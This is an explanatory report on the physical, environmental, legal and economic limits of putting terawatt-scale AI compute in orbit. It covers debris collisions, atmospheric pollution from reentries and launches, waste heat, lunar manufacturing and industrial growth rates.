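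The result is an overestimate, partly because dead satellites that start in the same lane would at first move together at low relative speeds, and their orbits would drift apart only as they sank. But the exact result matters less than the fact that collisions rise with the square of the number of dead satellites. The formula gives about one collision a year if only 0.1% are dead, but more than 3,000 if 1% of 5.7 million are dead.

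Running a terawatt of compute in orbit therefore depends on deorbiting nearly every satellite before it fails, or on sending another spacecraft to collect those that do fail. Altitudes below 600 km are also preferable, because drag there brings down failed satellites within years.

### What Starlink's record shows

SpaceX's Starlink is the largest satellite constellation in history, and it has had no known collision with another satellite. Its satellites automatically made about 300,000 maneuvers in 2025 to avoid others. They move when the chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million, while many operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000.

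This is good evidence that software can manage thousands of satellites, and probably tens of thousands. At Starlink's rate of about 33 maneuvers per satellite a year, a million satellites would make roughly one maneuver every second. The rate might be lower if the satellites flew in orderly lanes, because they would rarely have to avoid each other. But each satellite would encounter more debris and more satellites from competing operators.

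SpaceX reported in 2022 that about 1% of its satellites had failed after reaching their working orbit. For Starlink, that meant a few dozen dead satellites, most of which came down within a few years. The same rate in the higher Starmind bands would leave 10,000 dead satellites in orbit for much longer. SpaceX has probably lowered its failure rate since then, but it would have to cut it by another factor of ten or more.

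The company's own decisions also support the case for low altitudes. In January 2026, it announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 to 480 km for safety, because there is less debris at the lower altitude and failed satellites fall out of orbit faster. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a plan to put most of a far larger constellation above 600 km.

Avoiding collisions also requires other operators to cooperate. In December 2025, SpaceX complained that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed within about 200 meters of a Starlink satellite without coordination. FCC (2026) rules adopted in July require operators to share their satellites' location data, but a US agency cannot impose this on China's constellations.

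### What burned satellites leave behind

When a satellite reenters, its aluminum melts, vaporizes and combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide, mostly at altitudes of 50–80 km. The particles take years to sink. Researchers from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, flew instruments through the stratosphere and reported in 2023 that about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles there contained metals from burned spacecraft.

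In 2025, a group led by Christopher Maloney at NOAA and the University of Colorado simulated the release of 10,000 tonnes of aluminum oxide a year, a level that reentries might reach around 2040. In the simulation, the particles gathered near the poles and changed temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by up to 1.5°C. They also slowed the winds around the South Pole, which influence the ozone hole, by up to 10%.

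A terawatt of satellites with a five-year life would bring down 2–8 million tonnes a year, the same mass that rockets would have to launch. Dividing this by 10,000 suggests 200–800 times the simulated amount, but that compares whole satellites with oxide. A 2024 study from the University of Southern California estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite made of 30% aluminum leaves about 30 kilograms of oxide, or 12% of its mass. On that basis:

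| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Mass reentering per year | Aluminum oxide per year | Compared with the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 2.0 million tonnes | 240,000 tonnes | 24 times |
| 18 kg | 3.6 million tonnes | 430,000 tonnes | 43 times |
| 41 kg | 8.2 million tonnes | 980,000 tonnes | 98 times |

Computing satellites may contain less than 30% aluminum, since much of their mass is silicon, copper and carbon fiber. At 10% aluminum, the lightest satellites would still produce eight times the simulated amount. Nobody knows much about how the other burned materials affect the atmosphere.

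The effects would not simply be 24 or 98 times as large, because particles in dense clouds clump together and bigger particles fall out faster. The effects would probably be substantial, but their size is unknown because no published simulation comes close to these quantities. For comparison, meteoroids bring in roughly 10,000–20,000 tonnes of material a year, about 1% of it aluminum.

### Soot and water from rockets

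Rockets release soot directly into the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and stays for years because no rain washes it out. In 2022, Maloney's group simulated the effects of releasing 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year and found that parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5–2°C and lost some ozone.

Starship burns methane, which makes much less soot than the kerosene in a Falcon 9, but measurements from large methane engines in flight are scarce. The simulation still gives a threshold. With 13,333 flights a year and 4,500 tonnes of propellant each, Starships would burn 60 million tonnes a year:

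> 10,000 tonnes of soot ÷ 60,000,000 tonnes of propellant ≈ 0.17 grams per kilogram

Researchers usually assume that kerosene rockets emit about 20 grams of soot per kilogram, so methane engines would have to emit less than a hundredth as much to stay below the simulated amount. For the heavier satellites, which need four times as many flights, the threshold is about 0.04 grams per kilogram. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because part of the propellant burns in the lower atmosphere, where rain removes the soot.

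Burning methane also produces about 2.25 kilograms of water for each kilogram of fuel, or 29 million tonnes a year in the lighter case and about 120 million in the heavier one. In 2022, the Hunga Tonga volcano put about 150 million tonnes of water into the stratosphere and raised the water content there by 10%. Only part of the rocket exhaust would get that high, but it would do so every year. The carbon dioxide is a smaller problem, at 0.1–0.4% of world emissions from fossil fuels.

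### Disposal that avoids reentry

The disposal orbits SpaceX has asked for would keep metal out of the atmosphere, but sending satellites away from Earth takes much more propellant than bringing them down. With thrusters like Starlink's, whose exhaust leaves at about 25 km per second, the options for a satellite at 850 km compare roughly as follows:

- **Reentry:** 1–2% of the satellite's mass in propellant
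- **Storage orbit above 2,000 km:** about 2%
- **Orbit around the Sun:** about 26%

An orbit around the Sun would make each satellite about a third heavier at launch, so launching the satellites would take about a third more flights and produce more soot. Each satellite's thrusters would also have to run for many months at the end of its life.

Moving dead satellites to a storage orbit is cheap, but at a terawatt of compute, 1.1 million would go there every year. Drag there is too weak to bring them down, so they would stay for thousands of years and collide with one another, and some of the fragments would cross lower orbits. Recycling the hardware in orbit would avoid both problems, but no one has done it.

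Longer-lived satellites are the most practical improvement, since a ten-year life would cut the mass that reenters by the same 38% as the launches.

### Effects on astronomy

The AAS expects such large satellites to be "extremely bright objects" that remain visible longer than Starlink satellites, because higher satellites stay in sunlight longer after dusk.

A satellite at 850 km is visible from the ground when it is within about 28° of overhead, measured from Earth's center. Someone directly under the dawn-dusk line would have about 16% of each lane above the horizon. If a million satellites flew in such lanes, about 160,000 would be above the horizon at once, most of them low in the sky, compared with a few thousand stars visible to the naked eye. This would happen at dusk and dawn, when astronomers search for asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction. Near the equator at midnight,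 the same satellites would be out of sight.

The satellites' brightness is harder to predict. Solar panels in a dawn-dusk orbit face the Sun, so people on the night side of Earth would mostly see their unlit backs. This could make the satellites much dimmer than their size suggests, although the body and edges would still reflect light. The prototypes planned for early 2027 should resolve much of this uncertainty.

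Dark coatings cannot hide a radiator's heat from infrared telescopes. A radiator at about 50°C emits most strongly at a wavelength near 9 micrometers, which ground-based telescopes observe. GeekRadar lists this as a separate objection from the AAS.

### Whose rules apply

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments have to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. US law therefore applies on board a US-registered satellite. Privacy laws can also apply. The European Union's data protection law, for example, covers many companies that serve people in Europe, wherever their computers are.

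No international body limits the number of satellites. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies, but Starmind's main links are lasers, and its FCC license covers radio only for backup and emergencies. The FCC, which regulates radio, has made the main US decision about a million satellites without reviewing their potential effects on the atmosphere. The FAA's environmental review covers launches from Texas.

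The rules on liability for damage are also weak. The country that launched a satellite has to pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, but it has to pay for damage in orbit only if the country was at fault. After a chain of collisions, it would be very difficult to prove whose fragment hit which satellite.

The license requires SpaceX to report to regulators twice a year how many satellites it has launched and removed, according to Newsweek, and how often it acted to avoid a close approach, according to GeekRadar. If failures rise with the first few thousand satellites, the FCC can still refuse the higher bands. Acting would be much harder after several hundred thousand are in orbit.

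### Dependence on one company

SpaceX owns the only rocket that could soon launch at this scale, as well as the satellites and the Starlink network that connects them. Since acquiring xAI, it also owns a developer of AI models. Rivals that want to compute in orbit may have to buy launches and laser terminals from SpaceX, and Starcloud already buys its terminals from it. When rockets are scarce, SpaceX could favor its own satellites without breaking any condition of its Starmind license.

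The license itself does not give SpaceX a monopoly. The FCC is still reviewing other proposals for orbital data centers, as EconoTimes reports, and Blue Origin and China are developing large rockets. But later operators would have to fit around the lanes that SpaceX fills first. This constraint matters far more in the dawn-dusk band than in low orbit generally.

Satellites that depend on shared systems can also fail together. In July 2025, a software fault shut down Starlink service worldwide for about two and a half hours. Satellites can steer on their own for a while, so an outage of that length doesn't affect collision avoidance, but a longer one would leave little margin. A group including the astronomer Samantha Lawler estimated in late 2025 that if all satellites lost the ability to maneuver, a collision would be likely within days, compared with several months in 2018. With a hundred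 times as many satellites, a collision would be likely far sooner.

### Theft and attack

Putting hardware in orbit would protect it from physical access, as Forethought argues, but not from hackers, who could copy a model's parameters over the links the operator uses to manage the satellites. Running one model on millions of satellites would also mean millions of copies, probably all with the same software flaws. Hacking is a more likely threat than physical access on Earth too, so moving to orbit would improve security only modestly.

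A physical attack on a gigawatt of compute might need to hit only one site on the ground, but in orbit it would have to destroy about 5,700 satellites, each with its own missile. An attacker would therefore look for a way to damage many satellites at once, such as creating debris. Russia produced about 1,500 trackable fragments when it destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021. A nuclear explosion in orbit would be worse. The US Starfish Prime test in 1962 damaged or disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

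Cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a Viasat network without touching the satellite. A similar attack on Starmind's control system could take the computing offline and, if it stopped the satellites from steering, endanger everything else in the same orbits.

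## Extending the projection beyond one terawatt

Multiplying the earlier results by 10, 100 and 1,000 shows which limits AI compute reaches first as it grows past a terawatt. The table assumes that satellites last five years and weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Musk's figure.

| Compute in place | 10 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed at present prices, compared with world output | About the same | 10 times | 100 times |
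| Off-grid solar farms, share of the world's land | 0.7% | 7% | 67% |
| Starship flights per day, if in orbit | 370 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| Panels' share of the dawn-dusk band from 500 to 1,002 km | 0.4% | 4% | 36% |
| Heat from the computers, if on Earth | 0.02 W/m² | 0.2 W/m² | 2 W/m² |

The first problem is money, since 10 TW of compute would have to earn about as much as the entire world economy produces today. The next is room in low orbit. Satellites need wide gaps between them, so the densest arrangement considered earlier held only 1.6 TW, even though 10 TW of satellites would leave the band almost empty. At 100 TW, solar farms on Earth would cover an area the size of the United States. Heat becomes a global problem only near 1,000 TW.

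### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Spread over Earth's 510 million km², one terawatt is about 0.002 watts per square meter. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that all human energy use today, about 20 TW, adds 0.04 W/m². The greenhouse gases people have released add 2.7 W/m², including a little over 2 from carbon dioxide. A thousand terawatts of computing would therefore warm the planet about as strongly as the added carbon dioxide does now.

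Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

> temperature rise = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvins, Q is the waste heat per square meter, A = 0.3 is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, and S = 1,360 W/m² is the strength of sunlight. The resulting warming is 0.06°C at 100 TW, 0.6°C at 1,000 TW and about 6°C at 10,000 TW. Some ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide.

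These temperatures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapor in warmer air. For the waste heat expected over the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gives 0.36°C, while a detailed climate simulation by Mark Flanner gave 0.44–0.54°C. If doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, which is the usual estimate, 1,000 TW would cause about 1.5°C.

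In 1969, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that the heat produced by human activity could rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, and at that rate it would take over 300 years to rise from 20 TW to 10,000 TW. If AI compute kept growing 1.8-fold a year, as on the middle path, it would rise from 1 TW to 10,000 TW in 16 years.

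Balbi and Lingam's paper seems to underestimate how much power a civilization can use before its planet becomes uninhabitable. It puts the limit at 0.85–0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of energy use. That is 300–1,000 TW, but by the paper's own formula 1,000 TW warms Earth by only 0.6°C. Balbi and Lingam may have left out a factor of 1,360, the strength of sunlight, in which case the limit is several hundred thousand terawatts.

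For data centers that run on gas, carbon dioxide matters much sooner than waste heat. A terawatt of efficient gas plants would emit about 3 billion tonnes of it a year. Roughly half stays in the air, so after about two years the accumulated carbon dioxide would trap more heat than the plants release.

### Why the source of the power matters

A nuclear plant releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked in atoms, and a power satellite beams down energy that would have missed Earth. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. It warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than whatever it covers:

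> extra heat per watt of electricity = (ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) ÷ panel efficiency

Balbi and Lingam consider an ideal panel that reflects nothing and turns all sunlight into useful power. On ground that reflects 30% of sunlight, it adds 0.3 watts of heat per watt. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they have to cover more ground and do less well:

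| Source of power | Heat added to Earth per watt of computing |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, 33% efficient | 3 W |
| Gas plant, 60% efficient | 1.7 W |
| Microwaves beamed from orbit | 1.5 W |
| Solar panels on desert that reflects 30% | 1 W |
| Solar panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.5 W |
| Computers and panels in low dawn-dusk orbit | About 1.3 W |

The solar rows use an assumed panel reflectance of 10%. The microwave row uses the losses from the earlier comparison and includes the part of the beam that misses the receiver, because most of that part still hits the ground.

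Some of the heat that an orbital data center radiates reaches Earth, which explains the last row. From 850 km up, Earth fills much of the view, and about a fifth of the infrared that a Sun-facing panel emits goes toward the planet. SpaceX's AI1 satellite has about 5 m² of panel per kilowatt of computing, which absorbs about 6 kilowatts of sunlight. Around 1.3 kilowatts of that reaches Earth as infrared, adding heat to the planet because the sunlight would otherwise have missed it.

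Moving computers to low orbit therefore does little to reduce planetary heating, although Balbi and Lingam note that heat arriving at the top of the atmosphere warms the surface less than heat released on the ground. At the height of geostationary orbit, well under 1% of the infrared they emit would reach Earth. This heating doesn't matter at one terawatt, but avoiding the heat limit would require placing computers much farther out than current plans do.

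### The Sun's output as a ceiling

About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth. The Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much in all directions, or 386 trillion TW (3.86 × 10²⁶ watts).

That ratio probably explains the claim in Forethought's closing comparison that computing in space can grow "nine orders of magnitude" beyond the ceiling on Earth. The arithmetic is correct if Earth's ceiling is all the sunlight that reaches it. Nobody could use that much on the ground, so the real gap is larger. With a ceiling of 1,000 TW, it is between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude.

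But the claim is true only of space around the Sun, not of the low orbits that the rest of Forethought's analysis covers. If panels filled the dawn-dusk band, with no gaps for steering, they could supply about 2,800 TW. That is only a few times the level at which heat becomes a serious problem on the ground.

The number of doublings to a ceiling is the logarithm of the ratio:

> doublings = log₂(3.86 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 10¹² W) ≈ 48

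| Starting from 1 TW | Doublings | Time at 1.8-fold growth a year | Time at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TW | 10 | 12 years | 350 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 17 | 21 years | 610 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 48 | 57 years | 1,700 years |

If AI power demand kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed the Sun's output before the end of this century, so growth has to slow down long before then. Expanding to other stars would not sustain the trend, because the nearest is more than four light-years away. Even if a civilization expanded at close to the speed of light, the number of stars it could reach would grow only as the cube of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential.

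### The 100 TW in Musk's share award

The largest compute target in a legal document is 100 terawatts per year, a condition of Musk's pay. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an award of 302 million restricted shares, worth about $41 billion at the expected offering price of $135. The shares vest in twelve steps as the company's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but none vest until SpaceX also completes "non-Earth-based data centers capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year".

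The wording mixes up installed capacity and annual additions, since a data center can't deliver 100 TW "per year". The 100 TW could be the data centers' total capacity, as the phrase about completing them suggests, or the capacity SpaceX adds each year, as "per year" suggests.

| | 100 TW installed | 100 TW added every year |
|---|---|---|
| New satellites needed per year | 20 TW | 100 TW |
| Mass at 10 kg/kW | 200 million tonnes | 1 billion tonnes |
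| Starship flights per day | 3,700 | 18,000 |
| Wafer starts per year | 7 billion | 35 billion |
| Wafers compared with TSMC's output | 420 times | 2,100 times |
| Cost at $35 billion per gigawatt | $700 trillion | $3,500 trillion |

At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the mass and the number of flights would be four times as large. For comparison, about 2,600 tonnes of payload were launched to orbit worldwide in 2025, according to the filing. Even under the easier interpretation, the expansion would cost almost six times the world's current annual economic output.

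Musk's own hopes for Starship fall far short of this. Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk told investors in August 2026 the rocket would probably launch 10 million tons a year eventually. At his figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, that is 1 TW a year. On the harder reading, the fuel alone would take about twice the world's natural gas production.

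The award is poor evidence that anyone expects 100 TW soon. It has no deadline, and Musk can vote the shares whether or not they vest. A separate award of a billion shares requires a colony of a million people on Mars. SpaceX's board decides when the company has met a condition, and Musk has enough votes to elect a majority of the board, so the vague wording could eventually affect whether the shares vest.

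### Making satellites on the Moon

SpaceX plans to launch some of this compute from the Moon. The filing says that a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" and describes a mass driver, a track that would use electromagnets to throw cargo off the Moon without rockets. On the August call, Musk said factories staffed largely by robots would build the satellites there.

Leaving the Moon takes a speed of about 2.4 km per second, compared with 11.2 km per second for Earth. The energy needed rises with the square of the speed, so launching a kilogram from the Moon takes about a twentieth as much energy as launching it from Earth. The Moon also has no air to slow the cargo down or burn it up.

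> track length = speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

At an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity, a 2.9 km track would be enough. Large, thin solar panels might need a gentler launch, and at 10 times Earth's gravity the track would be 29 km long. Launching a billion tonnes a year would take about 90 GW with perfect efficiency, or 180 GW if half the energy is lost. A satellite weighing 10 kg per kilowatt would take less than a day to produce the energy used to launch it, while one launched by Starship takes 38 days to match the energy in the rocket's methane.

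Launching a billion tonnes a year from the Moon would mean launching about 32 tonnes every second, which would require many tracks running without a break.

A lunar factory would avoid millions of rocket flights through the atmosphere and have a huge supply of raw material. These are better arguments for it than saving fuel. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that a lunar factory would likely make economic sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch, but Forethought estimates that propellant is only about 6% of the cost of a Starship launch if the rocket flies ten times.

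Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon and also contains aluminum, iron and oxygen. These elements make up most of a solar panel and its frame. The soil has very little carbon, hydrogen or copper. Chips would be the hardest part to make there, because a fab depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, but they are also the lightest part to ship. A bare wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 35 billion wafers for 100 TW weigh 4.5 million tonnes. Packaging would add to that, but the total might still fit within Musk's 10 million tons a year. The most plausible plan is therefore to ship the chips from Earth and make nearly everything else on the Moon.

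| Step | What anyone has shown |
|---|---|
| Making solar cells from lunar soil | Blue Origin did it on Earth with imitation soil |
| Electromagnetic launch at 2.4 km/s | A US Navy railgun reached 2.5 km/s in 2008 with a small projectile |
| Landing heavy cargo on the Moon with Starship | Not yet attempted |
| Mining and refining on the Moon | Nothing |
| A robotic factory on the Moon | Nothing |

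*Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that NASA plans to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032, and that SpaceX is competing for $10 billion in contracts to build it. The base could test some of these steps on a small scale. In 2025, NASA asked for a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, and the mass drivers described above would need about a million times that much power.

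SpaceX warned investors in an earlier filing that orbital data centers and settlements on the Moon rely on unproven technologies and might never become commercially viable (Wang, 2026). A lunar industry that supplies even one terawatt a year before 2050 looks very unlikely unless robots can do almost all the work.

### Collectors around the Sun

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that capture most of its light. A solid shell would be unstable, so later proposals use a swarm of separate collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in Six Hours*, work out how to build one by taking the planet Mercury apart:

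1. Robots land on Mercury and build one square kilometer of solar collectors.
2. The energy powers mining machines and mass drivers, which throw material into orbit around the Sun.
3. Factories turn the material into more collectors, which supply more energy for mining.
4. The cycle repeats until the planet is gone.

By one estimate, turning Mercury into solar collectors would take about 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. The estimate assumes that collectors convert a third of the sunlight into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into launching material, that half of Mercury's mass is usable, and that it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors.

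Energy and raw material would not limit growth beyond one terawatt. In less than an hour and a half, the Sun emits enough energy to pull all of Mercury apart against its own gravity. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to about 4 kg/m². That is enough for the panels with built-in chips that Gaalema and colleagues propose, which would weigh 3.1 kg/m².

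Temperature is a bigger problem for computing. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is almost seven times as strong as at Earth's, and a flat panel facing it would reach about 260°C. If a swarm used the Sun's whole output and kept its radiators at 60°C, its outer surface would have to be about 1.4 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Half of Mercury would then provide only 0.3 kg/m², a tenth as much as in the Gaalema design. A swarm of chips like today's would either need more material than that or have to use only a small part of the sunlight.

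A partial swarm of satellites around the Sun would be a much smaller project than a complete one. At 8.1 m² per kilowatt, 1,000 TW would take 8 million km² of panels, which is tiny compared with the space available in solar orbit. The swarm would avoid the crowding and heat near Earth. A signal's round trip to satellites 1.5 million km away would take at least ten seconds, but a long AI task could tolerate that delay.

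Spacecraft have used solar panels near Mercury, and NASA's MESSENGER probe orbited the planet for four years, but no spacecraft has made a soft landing there. More importantly, growing from one square kilometer to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months for 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume machines that can copy themselves from raw rock, which nobody has built even on Earth.

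### Could industry double every year?

Some researchers expect AI to make growth like this possible. Every factory needs people to build and run it, and the number of workers grows slowly. If robots could do all physical work, including making more robots, the workforce would grow as fast as industry. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides this transformation into three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Robots then take over the work and build copies of themselves, and much later, factories assemble products atom by atom. A related article, *The Industrial Explosion*, estimates that the first phase alone could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would double it, better-run organizations would triple it, and more people in manual jobs would double it again.

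Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The basic relation is simple:

> growth = (new machines made per year ÷ machines in use) − share that wears out

If a group of machines builds an equal number of new machines in a year and 10% wear out, the total grows by 90%. If half of the output goes to other uses, growth falls to 40% a year, and the total doubles in about two years.

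The economy as a whole would take much longer than a year to double. The buildings and equipment of the United States are worth roughly three times its annual output. Even if all of that output went into new capital and 5% of the old capital wore out each year, capital would grow about 28% a year and double in just under three years. Doubling every year therefore requires machines that pay for themselves much faster than average capital does, such as factories that run day and night without people. It also requires putting off the building of houses and roads.

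Forethought also discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week. Growth that fast could not last long, because 1 TW would reach the Sun's whole output in 48 weeks, and a cargo ship could hardly get to Mercury in that time.

Growth on Earth would soon run into the heat limit too. Energy use would rise from 20 TW to 1,000 TW in fewer than six doublings. Within about six years, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would have to move most new industry far from Earth, use energy much more efficiently or stop growing.

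Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A reader who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair because a calculation from existing factories shows how fast machines could multiply if nothing else limited their growth, but it can't show that governments would allow that growth or that owners would reinvest most of the output.

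Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. An industry can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part, and for AI that part is currently chipmaking. Robots could build fabs faster and make the mirrors for lithography machines, but a wafer spends months in production, and every new process would still need time for testing. Chipmakers achieved much of AI's present growth by moving capacity from phones and PCs. A whole economy has no outside capacity to draw on, so AI's growth isn't evidence that it could avoid bottlenecks.

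Even supporters of the idea expect it to start late. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI will automate thinking before physical work, and that robots will improve more slowly than AI. The computing power that a dollar of chips buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve its own software.

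If AI gets 200 GW of chips in 2030, and production then grows at the 14–25% a year considered earlier, additions reach 100 TW a year between 2058 and 2077. If automation instead let production double every year from 2040, they would reach it before 2050. Beyond a few terawatts, the projected date therefore depends far more on when robots automate production than on the mass of a satellite.

### Doing more with each watt

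Better efficiency increases the amount of computing without more power. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

> minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln(2)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B300 uses about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, about 100 million times the limit.

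The real gap is smaller because one operation erases many bits. The chip is a million times above the limit if each operation erases 100 bits, and 100,000 times above it if each operation erases 1,000 bits.

Ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient long before they reach the Landauer limit. Their transistors need enough voltage for signals to stand out from random noise, and much of the energy goes into charging the wires that carry data. Moving one bit one millimeter across a chip takes roughly 10⁻¹³ joules, tens of millions of times the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the standard chip technology, could become about 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that level around 2039. At 25% a year, they would reach it around 2047.

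A terawatt of such chips would do as much computation as 200 TW of the 2023 ones. That would match the computing power of Musk's 100 TW target, if built with today's hardware, and would require no lunar factory and no power plants beyond those supplying the first terawatt.

Going further would take a different kind of computer. Reversible computers avoid erasing bits, so the Landauer limit does not apply to them in the same way. However, they have to run slowly to save energy, and they exist only as small test devices. Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but a radiator at a tenth of the temperature emits only a ten-thousandth of the heat per square meter. Even if the chip used a tenth of the energy, it would need 1,000 times the radiator area for the same work.

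Software has no comparable known limit. Google's 33-fold reduction in energy per Gemini query in one year was far more than better chips could have achieved alone. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a terawatt could power 50 billion brains, about six for every person alive. This shows that physics allows a great deal of intelligence per watt, though it doesn't prove that computers can match the brain's efficiency.

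Efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for power so far. Each gain makes AI cheaper to run, and companies have responded by buying more compute. If hardware stopped getting more efficient around 2040 while demand for compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, power would have to grow at the same rate, and 1 TW would become 1,000 TW in less than eight years.
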